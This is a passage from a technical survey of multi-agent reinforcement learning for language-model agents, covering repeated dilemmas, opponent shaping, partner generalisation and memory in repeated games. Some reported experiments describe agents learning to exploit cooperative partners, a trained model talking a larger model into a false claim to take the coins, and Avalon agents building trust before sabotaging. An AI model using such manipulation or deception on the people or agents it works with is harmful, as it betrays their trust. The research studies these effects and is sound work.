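$$J_{\text{one}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\tau)\big], \qquad \tau \sim (\pi_\theta, \pi_{-i} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the task, $\tau$ is everything the agents write while working on it, $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies.

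For a series of $K$ interactions with memory, the objective becomes

$$J_{\text{series}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{k-1} R_i(\tau_k)\right], \qquad \tau_k \sim (\pi_\theta, \pi_{-i} \mid x_k, m_k), \qquad m_{k+1} = f(m_k, \tau_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the agents' memory at the start of interaction $k$. It starts empty, and the rule $f$ updates it after each interaction, for example by adding a log or a summary. The discount $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards.

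The series objective needs both of its new parts, the memory and the sum. Without the memory, if the tasks are drawn independently, nothing in one interaction can affect another. The objective is then $J_{\text{one}}$ multiplied by $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{K-1}$, so the same policy maximizes both. Without the sum, the agents could learn to use their logs, but they would have no reason to do anything in one interaction to benefit later ones.

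In the example of the two code reviewers, the reader can either list only the faults in a change on Monday or also explain how that part of the code works. The explanation takes up space, which lowers Monday's expected reward from 0.7 to 0.6. But the editor can refer to it on Tuesday, which raises Tuesday's expected reward from 0.7 to 0.9. Single-interaction training favours the bare list because it has the higher expected reward on Monday. With $\gamma$ at 1, training on the series favours the explanation, which has an expected total reward of 1.5 over the two days instead of 1.4.

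The usual recipe therefore leaves three gaps:

- An agent's behaviour now has no effect on the rewards it can earn in later encounters.
- Agents practise only with partners from their own training run.
- Situations that take many encounters to develop never come up.

The limited choice of partners is a separate limitation from short episodes. A developer could train on single interactions with many different partners, or on a long series of interactions with copies of one model.

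### Why defection wins in one round

The prisoner's dilemma shows what an agent can fail to learn when its behaviour has no later consequences. Suppose two sellers each choose whether to keep their price steady, which counts as cooperating, or to undercut the other, which counts as defecting. The table shows one seller's payoff:

| | Other seller cooperates | Other seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
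| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

A seller gets more by defecting whatever the other seller does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Training on single rounds pushes a model towards defection. If the other seller cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $5q + (1-q) = 1 + 4q$. Defecting therefore earns $1 + q$ more on average, whatever the value of $q$. Self-play doesn't change this, because the algorithm credits each player's move with that player's own payoff and treats the other player's behaviour as given.

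Now suppose that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another round with the same seller. Both sellers follow a simple rule: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If both keep to it, each can expect a total of

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

A seller who defects now gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

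Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3 \ge 5 - 4\delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so cooperation holds if the sellers expect at least one more round on average. When $\delta$ is 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting 9. When $\delta$ is 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 points and defecting about 5.4. In single-interaction training, $\delta$ is 0, and the sellers also lack the memory they would need to carry out the threat.

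A high enough $\delta$ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one seller always defects, the other's best response is to defect too, however long the series. The argument also fails if both sellers know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so in the round before it they have no later cooperation to protect, and so on back to the first. Training on a series of exactly ten rounds would have this problem if the agents could count the rounds.

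Weight updates connect one training episode to the next, because a model that defects in one episode affects what its partner learns. But the advantage includes only rewards from the current episode, so ordinary training gives no credit for that effect.

### What a shared reward fixes

A shared reward removes the incentive to defect. If both sellers receive the average of their payoffs, each gets 3 when both cooperate, 2.5 when only one does and 1 when neither does. Each seller then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even in a single round. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore not a serious objection to MMOA-RAG or s3.

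A team with a shared reward can still fail to learn actions that take effort now but help in later interactions. The reader's explanation on Monday benefits both reviewers, but single-interaction training discourages it because the benefit comes on Tuesday. A shared reward also doesn't expose the agents to new partners or to the situations that arise late in a series of interactions.

More turns don't solve these problems either. Reviewing Monday's change, for however many turns, teaches the reader nothing about how its comments will affect Tuesday's change.

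### Partners from the same training run

Agents trained together may rely on habits that only their training partners have. This matters because connected agents often belong to different owners and will have to work with partners they never trained with, as *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) points out.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains one way that agents can succeed together in training but fail with new partners. Suppose two agents each get a reward of 1 if at least one of them does a job, but doing it reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. One stable outcome is that one agent always works and earns 0.6, while the other never works and earns 1. If two idle agents from different training runs are then paired, nobody does the job and both get 0. If two workers are paired, they get the job done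 but duplicate the effort.

In a simple cooking game where each agent received a small penalty for its own movement, ordinary PPO with small networks converged to this kind of free-riding in all 30 training runs. The agents did well with the partners they had trained with and much worse with agents from other runs.

Qu and colleagues' remedy is to train an agent against a version of its partner that is slightly worse than the real one. The agent maximizes

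$$\min_{p}\left[\,U_i(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, x_{-i})\right]$$

where $x_i$ is its own strategy, $x_{-i}$ is the partner's real strategy and $U_i$ is the agent's expected payoff. An adversary chooses the strategy $p$ that hurts the agent most, but the KL term, a measure of the difference between two strategies, penalises it for straying far from the real partner. A larger $\tau$ allows bigger changes. An idle agent does badly in this training because the adversary can make the partner stop working too.

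The researchers also trained four Qwen models to discuss maths problems and then paired models of different sizes. They counted an answer as correct only if both agents gave it. The models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters together got 71.0% right with ordinary PPO and 84.8% with the new method. The other five pairs gained between 1.7 and 4.3 points. These results show that training can make agents more robust to new partners. However, the table has no scores for the original pairs, so we can't tell how much accuracy an agent loses when it leaves its original partner.

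One result suggests that an agent's success can depend heavily on its partner. With ordinary PPO, the smallest Qwen model and its 4-billion-parameter partner were both right 84.5% of the time. When the small model was paired with an untrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead, its accuracy fell to 37.9%, probably because it had been adopting the 4-billion-parameter model's answers.

Language models can sometimes work well with new partners. Guo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for one role, then used a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family for the other roles. This mixed team did better than a team that used the untrained larger model in every role. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested untrained language models on the card game Hanabi, and teams that mixed two models seemed to score between the teams made up of each model alone. Traditional reinforcement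 learning agents usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners. Language models may have an advantage because they share a language and many conventions from their earlier training.

### Unfamiliar tasks and team structures

Agents can perform well in a team structure they haven't trained in if their jobs resemble what they already know. Zeng and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter model that had been trained alone and used it for every role in their workflow of three solvers and an aggregator. The resulting team scored 2.8 points higher on maths than a team trained in that workflow with separate weights, and 11.6 points higher than one trained in it with shared weights. Three of the four roles were to solve the problem, which the model had already practised.

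Moving agents into each other's roles can reduce performance much more when the roles are more specialised, as Zhao and colleagues found when they swapped the weights of their two Plan-Path agents.

Some algorithms adapt a team without changing any weights, by choosing the agents' roles and connections (which agents read whose output). Jang and Kim (2026) tested two of these algorithms in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, using six kinds of questions, including law, science and maths. For one of them, connections learned on other kinds of questions changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +2.8 points. Roles learned on other kinds of questions lowered it by 8.6 to 18.6 points.

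Much of the loss in accuracy may have come from the answer format. Agents using a team structure learned on yes/no questions got 0.6% of the legal questions right, because they kept answering "true" or "false" to multiple-choice questions. Structures learned on the other four kinds of questions averaged about 60%, close to the 63.5% for the structure learned on legal questions.

A team can also score well after it has stopped working as designed. The structure learned on legal questions scored 41.8% on science problems, slightly more than the structure learned on science. But a measure of how distinctly the agents kept to their roles fell to 22% of the value it had on legal questions. In one case, an agent whose role was to extract legal text tried to do a physics calculation. The underlying model was strong enough to find many answers without the intended teamwork.

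Trained habits can carry over to new tasks without improving the results much. In *TeamGym* (2026), a coordinator questions agents that hold different information and then makes a decision. Joint training raised the score from 11.97% to 22.38% on problems derived from one collection of contracts. On 26 problems from a different collection, the coordinator questioned every agent on 20 problems before training and on all 26 after, but the score rose only from 5.12% to 5.58%.

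Training on varied team structures seems to help. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, gave each agent part of a table of ratings and asked the team to find the option with the highest total. Five training settings varied the number of agents, the division of information and the length of the discussion. A message's reward depended on how much it reduced the team's uncertainty about the correct option $y^*$:

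$$\Phi = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

Here $K_i$ is what agent $i$ knows, and a program computes the probability from the ratings available to that agent. If a message raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, $\Phi$ falls by 2 bits. An agent gets no reward for repeating something that everyone knows and is penalized for inventing a rating.

All three models trained this way improved on all seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks tested. This is good evidence that skills such as sharing and requesting information can transfer to new tasks. It is weaker evidence that they can transfer to new partners, because the agents trained with copies of themselves.

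An orchestrator can also use roles that were not part of its training. In *AgentConductor* (2026), an orchestrator trained on programming could assign work to a web searcher and a visual checker added after training. The system solved 15.8% of a small set of general tasks, but that score alone doesn't show how much the new roles helped.

### Situations that take time to develop

An agent can learn some things about a partner only after several encounters. After one false alarm, the editor can't tell whether the reader is careless or made a rare mistake, but after 12 in 30 reviews, it would make sense to check that reader's comments more carefully. In single-interaction training, the memory $m_k$ is always empty, so the editor never practises using such a record.

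Long series of interactions also create new problems. Monday's explanation may be out of date by Friday, or a summary may have left out the reason for an earlier decision. One agent may mistake another's error for defection and retaliate, leading the other to retaliate too. A language model may handle some of these situations well because its pretraining data included similar ones, but single-interaction training doesn't reward it for handling them well or correct it when it fails.

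Even within one task, a language model can struggle to work around its partner's limits. *NestRL* (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-6.1 in a cooking task. The agent succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt, and 89% of the time with adaptive partners that could prepare every recipe. It succeeded only 33% of the time when the adaptive partners had different abilities and so couldn't always follow its choice of recipe. Experience with the same partner could help an agent learn that partner's limits, though this experiment didn't test that.

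There is also little evidence about teams much larger than those used in training, a question Zhang calls under-studied. Zhang notes that the company behind Kimi reports training an orchestrator with up to 100 sub-agents and later running systems with up to 300. The company also reports runs of up to 4,000 steps, but Zhang found no open benchmark that tests teams on runs that long.

### When the limit matters

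Single-interaction training may be the right choice for one-off tasks. Someone who wants a program for one contest problem doesn't need the coder and tester to remember the previous problem, and a retrieval pipeline that answers unrelated questions from strangers doesn't need to remember earlier questions. If the developer also clears the agents' contexts between tasks in deployment, training on a series of tasks would prepare them for a situation that never occurs.

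Training on a series also takes more compute and time. A series of ten reviews requires about ten times as much text as one review, and each review has to wait for the one before it. Credit assignment becomes harder as well. Zhang argues that when every decision in a run receives the same final reward, each decision's contribution is harder to identify in longer runs. A series rewarded only at the end would have the same problem, although scoring each interaction separately would reduce it.

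The case for training on a series of interactions is strongest when agents keep a memory, meet the same partners again and have different interests. A company's purchasing agent might negotiate with the same supplier's agent every week. If it were trained only on separate negotiations, it would have learned to get the best price this week, but it would not have been rewarded for keeping the supplier willing to deal next week.

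## Repeated dilemmas: learning to cooperate without being exploited

The s3 agents with individual rewards could stay silent without consequences because nothing carried over to the next problem. Repeated encounters let a partner respond, but experiments show that ordinary reinforcement learning still makes language models selfish.

### Three repeated games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained pairs of agents on three games of ten rounds each. Each round is one interaction, and the agents can see what happened in earlier rounds. Training scores all ten rounds together, so an episode contains a whole series. The games are:

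- The iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the example of the two sellers. The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game, so that a model can't simply recall advice about it.
- Split No-Comm, in which two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, depending on its kind, and both agents know all the values. Each agent asks for a number of items of each kind. If the two requests add up to more than ten, each agent gets a share in proportion to its request.
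- Trust-and-Split, which has only ten coins but adds messages. Each agent privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The winning hand makes a coin worth 10 points to its holder, and the losing hand makes it worth 1. Each agent sends one message, and then both make their requests. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round, which exposes any lies.

In the two splitting games, an agent can greedily ask for everything or cooperate by leaving each item to the agent that values it more. In Trust-and-Split, an agent with the losing hand gains only 5 points by asking for all the coins, while its partner loses 50.

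These average payoffs per round follow from the rules:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy agent with a cooperative partner | 5 | 141.7 | 52.5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Both greedy | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative agent with a greedy partner | 0 | 68.3 | 25 |

All three games are therefore prisoner's dilemmas, but players gain much less from greed in the splitting games. By the same calculation as for the sellers, cooperation can hold in endless versions of the three games if each round counts at least 0.5, 0.24 and 0.1 times as much as the one before it, respectively. Training used discount factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.96, well above these thresholds.

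### Why ordinary training leads to greed

Piche and colleagues first used a multi-agent version of GRPO on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Two copies of a model play each other, and each learns from its own rewards. The algorithm runs several games with the same random seed, so each game has the same hands or item values. It compares an agent's total reward from a given round onward with the average in the other games.

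In all three games, every model's average reward ended at the level two greedy agents would get. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started above that level and gradually fell to it. In Split No-Comm, they learned to ask for everything, including items worth more to the other agent. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then both asked for all the coins.

Cooperation is stable once both agents reciprocate, but ordinary training gives them little reason to start. Suppose two agents in the prisoner's dilemma each cooperate half the time. Defecting gains an agent 1.5 points on average in the current round. Its partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 3.5 points, or 3.15 after discounting. If we count only the next round, cooperating is worthwhile only if it makes the partner at least 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A partner that cooperates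 regardless of earlier rounds gives the agent no incentive to cooperate, so the agent learns to defect.

An agent could create the incentive by retaliating when its partner defects. But the partner's weights stay the same during the ten rounds, so retaliation raises the agent's reward within an episode only if the partner already responds to it. Its larger benefit comes from changing what the partner learns over many updates, which ordinary training doesn't account for. The fixed number of rounds doesn't seem to cause the greed, because games of random length gave the same results.

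Rewarding both agents for the sum of their points produces cooperation, but the resulting agents are easy to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 49.9 points with each other but 17.5 against greedy agents, who got 50.6.

### LOLA and the idea of opponent shaping

*Opponent shaping* means learning while accounting for how one's actions change what the other agent learns. The "opponent" can be any other learner, including a potential partner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

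An ordinary learner improves its expected reward $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ as if the other agent's weights $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead imagines the other agent's next update and maximizes its own reward after that update:

$$V_1(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the imagined step. The update $\Delta\theta_2$ depends on $\theta_1$, because what the other agent learns depends on how the LOLA agent treats it. The LOLA agent can therefore steer that learning by changing its own behaviour.

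Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with very small policies in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents usually learned *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other agent's previous move. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the ordinary learner got −1.54. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the LOLA agent gained more.

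LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for language models.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to shape other agents. They assume that the other agent chooses actions more often the more valuable those actions are to it. An agent can then influence its partner by changing how much each of the partner's actions pays. From this they derive a small change to the advantage. Piche and colleagues give the first agent's move on round $t$ the credit

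$$C_t^1 = A_t^1 + \beta\gamma\, A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k^1$$

where $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ are the two agents' advantages on that round. The sum measures how well the first agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term, and with $\beta$ at 0 the method is ordinary multi-agent GRPO.

If the first agent has done well so far, the added term reinforces moves that accompany a good result for its partner. If the first agent has done badly, the term suppresses those moves. This rewards an agent for returning good treatment and retaliating against bad treatment.

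As an example of one update, two agents, Alice and Bob, play two shortened games of the prisoner's dilemma, each with two rounds, using the experiment's values of $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The algorithm divides all points by 5.

- In game 1, both agents cooperate twice, so each scores 0.6 per round.
- In game 2, Alice cooperates and Bob defects, and then both defect. Alice scores 0 and 0.2, and Bob scores 1 and 0.2.

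From the first round onward, Alice's discounted total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 in game 1 and 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 in game 2. Since each game is the other's baseline, Alice's first-round advantages are +0.96 and −0.96. On the second round, both agents have an advantage of +0.4 in game 1 and −0.4 in game 2. The credit for Alice's second move is then

$$\text{Game 1:}\quad 0.4 + 0.45 \times 0.4 \times (0.9 \times 0.96) \approx 0.56$$

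$$\text{Game 2:}\quad -0.4 + 0.45 \times (-0.4) \times (0.9 \times (-0.96)) \approx -0.24$$

The added term strengthens the reward for cooperating after cooperation and weakens the penalty for retaliating. Retaliation still has negative credit because the baseline comes from a game in which Bob never defected. AT-GRPO is designed to avoid this problem of comparing different histories. But if Alice had cooperated again while Bob kept defecting, her credit would now be much lower, at about −0.78. The added term widens the gap between retaliating and giving in from 0.2 to 0.54. Once Alice retaliates reliably, Bob can learn that defecting doesn't benefit him.

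Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero when the agents are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Mutual defection in every round is such an equilibrium, so the method must be applied before the agents settle into it.

Training requires both agents' rewards, which are easy to obtain when one developer runs both agents but not when the agents belong to competing companies. After training, an agent needs only its own observations.

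### How the trained agents treat others

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each game. In half of the games, the partner was an earlier version of the agent, stored as an adapter. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and retaliated against an agent that always defected. The table shows the average points per round in the other two games, with the trained agent's score first:

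| Partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained agent | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Cooperative agent | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |

The trained agents lost little to greedy partners. With each other, they reached 86% of the maximum in Split No-Comm and 83% in Trust-and-Split. They also exploited agents that cooperated unconditionally. Part of this exploitation comes from failed training, since two of the eight runs on each splitting game produced greedy agents. In Split No-Comm, two fully greedy agents out of eight could account for more than half of what the cooperative partners lost.

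The cooperative and greedy partners were hand-written programs or agents from other training runs, so the results against them show how the trained agents play with unfamiliar partners. The scores between trained agents don't show this, because each agent played only with a copy from its own run.

In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze one agent and trained another against it with ordinary GRPO to see whether the new agent could learn to exploit it. When the frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the 7-billion-parameter learner began to exploit it in Trust-and-Split after about 50 steps. In some games, the larger model accepted the learner's claim that scissors beat rock and that the learner should therefore get the coins. In a single run, GPT-5 nano was also exploitable. Against a frozen agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found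 no way to gain an advantage and learned to cooperate.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the splitting games, where it is harder to judge what counts as cooperation. Training therefore adds something beyond the instruction alone.

The method needs several parts to work. The table shows average points per round when agents play themselves, over three training runs:

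| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without grouping games by random seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the added term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Reliability is the main weakness. In the failed runs, the probabilities computed while generating text drifted from those used in training, and the agents stopped following the required format. All three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps, although the researchers hadn't tuned the settings for that model.

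The original Advantage Alignment method may also be hard to reproduce. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it for small networks in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, and none of their six runs reproduced its published result in the prisoner's dilemma. The original code for that experiment was not available, so a difference in implementation could explain the failure.

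### ShapeLLM: one agent learns more slowly than the other

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, used a more direct method called ShapeLLM. It gives one agent, the shaper, a longer episode than its opponent. Both agents start from Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, and each move is a single token. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agents play 20 rounds. The opponent then updates its weights with PPO, using only those rounds.
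2. They repeat this until they have played five sets of 20 rounds. The shaper's weights stay fixed, but its prompt contains the latest moves and a count of every outcome so far.
3. The shaper updates its weights to increase its total reward over all 100 rounds.

The shaper's episode therefore includes several of its opponent's updates. If a move in the first set changes what the opponent learns, the shaper receives credit for the effect on later sets. It doesn't need access to the opponent's weights or learning rule.

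The researchers first tested three games in which the agents' interests conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the other payoffs are the same as before. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, a player who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves, but both lose 5 if neither swerves.

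They then tested two games to see if a shaper could help both players. In the stag hunt, both players get 4 if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma with a higher payoff to the shaper for mutual cooperation, 6 instead of 3. The table shows the average points per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Opponent |
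|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with changed payoff | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up cooperating almost all the time while the shaper defected. The shaper reduced its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for a while, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. Opponents that started less cooperative needed longer encouragement, but the shaper still averaged at least 3.95 points against all of them.

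This result also shows the opponent's limits as a learner. It could have earned at least 1 point per round, ten times what it got, by always defecting. It may have failed to learn this because it had almost stopped trying to defect, so its training data contained few examples of the better move. A learner that explored more might be harder to exploit.

The shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a running count of outcomes within each set of 20 rounds, the prisoner's dilemma still ended in mutual defection. In chicken, the count seemed to help at first, but after the researchers relabeled the opponent's moves, the learner with the count got the worse outcome in every run.

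### When shaping leads to cooperation

ShapeLLM shows that opponent shaping makes an agent better at steering others towards outcomes that its own reward favours, so shaping doesn't produce cooperation by itself. In the stag hunt, the best outcome for the shaper is also the best for its partner. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM produced cooperation by increasing the shaper's reward for it.

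The other agent's ability to respond matters too. ShapeLLM trained its shapers only against ordinary learners, where exploitation increases their reward. Advantage Alignment trains agents that all use the same rule, so when one tries to exploit its partner, the partner retaliates.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues tested this explanation step by step in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), using small sequence models in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They first trained an agent against many random fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent's strategy and adapt during the game. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to exploit this adaptability by pushing the copy to cooperate on unfair terms. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

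In the same study, agents learned to cooperate through ordinary reinforcement learning, without any special term for shaping, when they played half of their games with other learners and half with random fixed strategies. They ended up defecting if they trained only with another learner, or if the researchers told them which strategy they faced. This suggests that ordinary training fails partly because the partners are too similar. But the variety has to be substantial. In the experiments by Piche and colleagues, agents that trained with earlier versions of themselves still became greedy without the added term. Nobody has shown yet that random strategies would be enough for large language models.

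A single agent can both cooperate and exploit, depending on its partner. Lee and colleagues used small networks and learned the update rule instead of designing it. Late in a series of prisoner's dilemma games, an agent with this rule cooperated in 16.4% of rounds against an ordinary learner, which cooperated in 92.9%. Paired with a copy of itself, the agent ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. When the researchers froze the agent's strategy after the first game against the ordinary learner, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the agent's changing behaviour had produced the learner's cooperation.

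Shapers of different designs often do badly together. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, two earlier methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, averaged 1.42 and 1.35 points against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, not far above the 1 point for mutual defection. In chicken they averaged 0.06 and 0.26, because both had learned to go straight. Agents from different companies could have the same problem if each had learned to expect others to yield.

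### From small games to open-ended work

Cooperation, defection and the losses that result are all easy to measure in these games, so the evidence that ordinary training fails is convincing, at least for models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Training failed in all three games and across several model families, even though the agents could see each other's past behaviour and had much to gain from cooperating.

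These successes are hard to generalize because tit-for-tat needs a reliable way to recognize defection, which the games provide by revealing every move. In a code review, an honest mistake can look the same as carelessness. Trust-and-Split is closer to real work because it has private information and free-form messages, but it still reveals every hand after each round, whereas a supplier's agent doesn't reveal its true costs after each negotiation.

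The reward is also harder to define outside a game. Advantage Alignment needs a numerical reward for each agent in each round. For a long project, the developer might have only one result at the end, or results that people judge differently.

Real groups may also have more than two agents, and the formula extends to them by adding a term for each additional agent, as *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains. Duque and colleagues trained small networks this way on a game in which seven agents harvest apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Their best agent outperformed the other methods they tested, and its group kept more of the apple patches alive for longer. The experiments with language models had only two players.

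Finally, the same kind of dilemma comes up in every round of these games. Agents can learn when to retaliate and when to forgive, but they never have to decide which parts of a past project matter for a different one.

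## Learning across a series of interactions

A developer can let an agent carry information from one interaction to the next by putting a log or notes in its context, without training it on a series of interactions. In 2026, several groups tested this with *prompted* agents, which are existing language models given instructions but no further training.

### Longer memories and cooperation

A longer memory can make prompted agents less cooperative. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model play each other for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models on four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and let the agents see between 0 and 80 past rounds. The prompt told the agents that another round would follow with 99% probability, so they had no obvious last round in which to defect. The table shows how often agents cooperated in five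 of the 28 combinations of model and game:

| Model and game | No memory | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4% | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0% | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout, public goods | 3.8% | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5% | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

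A short memory usually helped, since agents can't reciprocate without one. As the memory grew longer, cooperation declined in 18 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten. Some of the 18 declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game.

The likely cause is that a single defection stays visible much longer when agents see 80 rounds instead of two. It can then keep prompting retaliation, which adds more defections to the record. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the record mattered more than its length.

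Reasoning before each move often made the problem worse. In the game where this effect was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated in every round when it answered directly with 80 rounds in view, but in only 6.9% of rounds when it reasoned first.

The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B to imitate reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and by 15 to 79 percentage points in the other three games. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. The model also played against copies of itself, so the results don't show whether it would still retaliate against a partner that exploited it.

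### Reputations in repeated games of Avalon

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had five GPT-5.1 agents play 50 consecutive games of Avalon. In this game, three good players try to complete missions that two hidden evil players can sabotage, and the group votes on who joins each mission. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about the other players, which they could read in later games.

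The agents used these notes, citing past behaviour 105 times in their discussions. Ellawela measured each player's reputation by counting the favourable descriptions of that player over the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the two players with the most such descriptions joined 46% more missions than the two with the fewest.

These reputations probably carried little useful information. All five players ran on the same model, and each game assigned new roles at random, so a trusted player was as likely as any other to be evil. Some agents noticed this, including one that warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

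Memory may still have helped the good team a little. In separate games with five to ten players, the evil team won 40 of 60 games when the agents had memory and 48 of 60 when they didn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

Deceivers can also exploit trust. Evil players sometimes let early missions succeed and then sabotaged a later one. They did this in 9 of 12 games when the model used medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did it in none of the six games in the same experiment, but in 27 of 76 other five-player games.

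### Knowing whom to trust

A record is more useful if a partner's aims stay the same. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five parties negotiate 20 different projects in a row. A deal needed four of the five votes, and one party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents updated a trust score for each of the other parties and carried over only those scores, not transcripts.

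The agents soon identified the saboteur. By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave it the lowest trust score in 82.5–100% of assessments. Every negotiation had a possible deal that all four honest parties could accept, but the trust scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. Some agents rejected a good proposal from a party they trusted because they hoped for a better offer. Others expected the saboteur to vote no and wrongly concluded that the deal would fail whatever they did.

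Instructions on how to use the scores helped some models. In negotiations with one demanding but honest party, the instructions raised Grok-4.1-Fast's agreement rate to as much as 68.5%, compared with 45.5% for agents without trust scores. Random scores with the same instructions made no significant difference, so the agents also needed accurate scores. Sarker and colleagues then gave agents with the instructions the scores that other agents had formed without them. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the agents without instructions had already known enough to do better.

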